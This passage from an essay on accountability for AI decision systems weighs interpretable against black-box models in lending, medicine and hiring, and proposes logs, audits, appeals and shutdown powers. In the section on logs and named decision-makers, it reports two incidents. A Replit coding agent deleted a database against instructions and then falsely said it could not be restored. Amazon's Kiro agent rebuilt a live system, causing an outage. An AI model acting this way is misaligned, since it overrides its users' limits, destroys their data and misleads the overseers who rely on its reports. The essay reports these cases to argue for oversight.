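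Larger rankings, however, seem to favor black-box models. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard that compares 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. Neural networks pretrained on many other tables took the top eleven places. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another. The leader had 1,405 points and the best linear model had 949. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the leader would beat the linear model on about 93% of datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that one such network had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 of its loan default datasets.

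Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. These results make that claim hard to defend. But they don't show that accuracy requires a black-box model, because the only readable models among the 41 methods were linear, and Rudin considers linear models too simple for most purposes. A linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age. The risk of reoffending actually falls with age and then levels off, a pattern an EBM can represent. Elo ratings also don't measure how much the methods differed in accuracy.

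A developer should try several interpretable methods before concluding that only a black-box model is accurate enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking among them. Newer methods may do better. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable, which outperformed other interpretable models on nearly every dataset, matched XGBoost on two and was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on the rest.

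Accuracy also matters to applicants, since a less accurate model wrongly refuses more people. Rudin has proposed banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The weaker rule seems better suited to lending, because it also covers cases in which the black-box model is slightly more accurate. The bank could then decide whether the gain justifies using a model that nobody can check by reading it.

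Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. In the loan case, an interpretable model trained on the same records would have made the same mistake about the code "closed", but anyone who read the model would have seen that it took points away for repaying early.

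### Medicine and unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come first, at least in medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being certain why it works. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), London holds that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows exactly how. On this view, patients should want a black-box model if it diagnoses more accurately than a readable one.

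*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison between black-box models and unexplained drugs as long as only medical outcomes matter. But medicine also involves deciding who gets scarce resources, and respect for people requires giving them reasons for how others treat them. This argument applies even more strongly to decisions about loans and benefits. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) adds that tolerating unexplained drugs doesn't make ignorance desirable, and that the comparison overlooks interpretable models that may perform equally well.

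The comparison also depends on how people know a treatment works. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare how the two groups do. Later patients receive the same compound. The developer in the loan case measured only how well its model ranked past borrowers. Nobody tested the model on this bank's applicants, and each update could change how it treats them.

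A model that performs well in one place may not perform well in another. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A hospital with different equipment could not rely on that network's earlier results.

London's argument therefore supports using an unreadable model when someone has run the equivalent of a trial. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) notes that information about a model's reliability can also help doctors justify following or overriding it in individual cases. The bank could run such a trial by randomly assigning applications to its old scorecard or the new model and comparing the results. But an applicant has less reason than a patient to accept "it works on average" as an answer, because a patient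 takes lithium for their own benefit and can refuse it, whereas the bank refuses a loan mainly to protect itself.

### Are people any easier to read?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics hold machines to a double standard. People have limited insight into what caused their own decisions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Nobody asks a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling. If a judge's stated reasons are enough, it seems unfair to demand to see a model's inner workings.

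A loan officer's stated reasons may be wrong or dishonest, but other people can challenge them. The applicant could ask whether the officer counted the early repayment against them, press for a clearer answer, and show what the code "closed" covered. The officer could then change the decision and avoid the same mistake next time. Nobody can question a credit score this way, and a language model's explanations of its own output are unreliable.

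In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person. A bank can run a loan application through a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, while a loan officer shown a second version would remember the first. But a fault in a model can do more harm than one officer's prejudice, because it affects applicants at every bank that bought the model.

It can be fair to demand different things of people and models. A loan officer should give reasons and respond to challenges. The people who choose a model should test it far more thoroughly than anyone could test an officer, because they can and because nobody can question the model. The bank could also use a scorecard, which is easier to read than either an officer's mind or a neural network.

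### Images, free text and language models

For some tasks, no readable model performs nearly as well as a neural network. Rudin attributes this to the low noise in these tasks. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two identical borrowers can have different outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a similar exception to the argument for simple models, in which a complicated function determines the outcome without noise.

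Developers can still make image models partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known examples. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not why it treated them as similar.

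A large language model that reads job applications or letters from people claiming benefits has no comparable readable substitute. But decisions based on these documents usually involve two tasks, such as finding out what a CV says and predicting how well the person will do the job. A language model may be the best tool for the first task, which involves little noise. The prediction involves a great deal of noise, so a readable model may do as well there.

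An employer could have a language model extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then score applicants with a readable rule. Applicants could check the extracted facts against their own CVs. A benefits office could do the same with the date someone lost a job. This approach would lose anything in a letter that did not fit the form, and a readable rule can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave, but officials could see that rule and change it.

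An employer that lets a language model recommend which applicants to reject is using an unreadable model for a part of the job that may not need one. The employer should have to show that using a readable method for that part would give worse results. If it can't test how the language model treats different groups of applicants, it shouldn't use the model to reject people.

### What people who cannot explain their model can still do

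Even if the developer and the bank have a good reason to use a black-box model, they can do a lot without reading its rules. The table applies six demands to the loan case.

| Demand | Who can meet it | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded reason for choosing the model | The bank, with figures from the developer | The bank did not seriously consider a readable model |
| Tests on the people concerned | The developer before the sale, and the bank on its own applicants | Neither knew how the model treated people like the applicant |
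| Logs of the version, inputs and threshold | The bank, because it runs the model | The bank made decisions that nobody could later reconstruct |
| An outside audit with adequate access | An independent auditor or regulator, if the developer and bank provide access | Outsiders had to take the companies' word for the results |
| A route of appeal | The bank | The bank had no way to learn from mistakes that applicants noticed |
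| A named person with power to withdraw the model | A senior manager at the bank, and another at the developer | Nobody could act quickly on a known fault |

The bank should record why it chose a model no one can read before it uses the model, because reasons it writes after a complaint may only be a defence. The record should list the readable models that the bank or developer tried and how accurate they were. The tests should compare applicants with different histories, as well as applicants from different groups, and should be repeated after every update.

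*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) is about AI agents that act on their own, but much of its advice applies to simpler models. It recommends that systems produce logs as they act, because an account generated afterwards can be false. In 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions not to touch it, then wrongly told the user that the data could not be restored. Incomplete logs are common. European product liability rules already let courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence it has to disclose.

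The access an auditor needs depends on what is likely to be wrong with the model. An auditor who could only submit applications might discover that early repayment lowered the score, but would need the training data and the definitions of its codes to find out why. To compare error rates across groups, the auditor would also need the bank to supply applicants' outcomes and protected characteristics.

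An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and who has the time and authority to change it. Otherwise, it will repeat the weaknesses of the loan officer's review. If an appeal reveals a fault in the model, the bank should look for other people affected. For example, after learning of the fault involving "closed", it could rerun every refused application from people who had repaid a loan early.

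The named person needs practical control as well as a title. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in a cloud service. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Medsker and Virmani report that Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but had never extended the rule to AI agents. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani conclude that the power to stop a system must be built into it, since a written policy may not restrain it. At the bank, the named manager would need to be able to switch off the model and use something else, such as the old scorecard.

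### Working out causes from certified logs

Logs are less useful if the parties to a dispute could have altered them. Du and Chen propose that every person or program in a system digitally sign each message, cite the earlier messages it relied on and state the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in batches so anyone can detect a changed or missing entry. After a harmful event, the system sets aside messages whose intended effects never occurred, then reruns the event with different messages removed to determine which ones made a difference. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a responsibility grade of ½.

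Du and Chen tested their system for assigning blame on groups of language models that worked together on maths problems, some of which had been given faults. They measured error as the total difference between the grades a method assigned and the correct ones. The error was 0.159 for their system and 0.589 for a language model asked to read the log and name the culprit. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, their system blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone. Forged log entries did not change the system's findings, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures, similar forgeries led it to blame an innocent party in all 450 tests.

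These results show that the system calculates responsibility accurately by Du and Chen's definition, but they used the same definition to set the correct grades, so the results don't show that the definition is right. All the physical accidents were simulated. On existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, no better than language models given the same logs. The system also cannot detect influence outside the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination there, it missed part of the responsibility, though it did not assign responsibility to anyone wrongly.

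The findings about who is culpable also depend heavily on which duties people wrote down beforehand. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the findings changed in 69.8% of cases. In the loan case, the data supplier would be culpable only if somebody had already given it a duty to define its codes.

A certified log at the bank could prove which version of the model produced the 0.30, what threshold applied, and that the officer confirmed the refusal. It would not explain the low score, because the mistake about "closed" entered the training data before the bank's log began. Tracing that mistake would also require the developer to keep a signed record of where its data came from and what each code meant.
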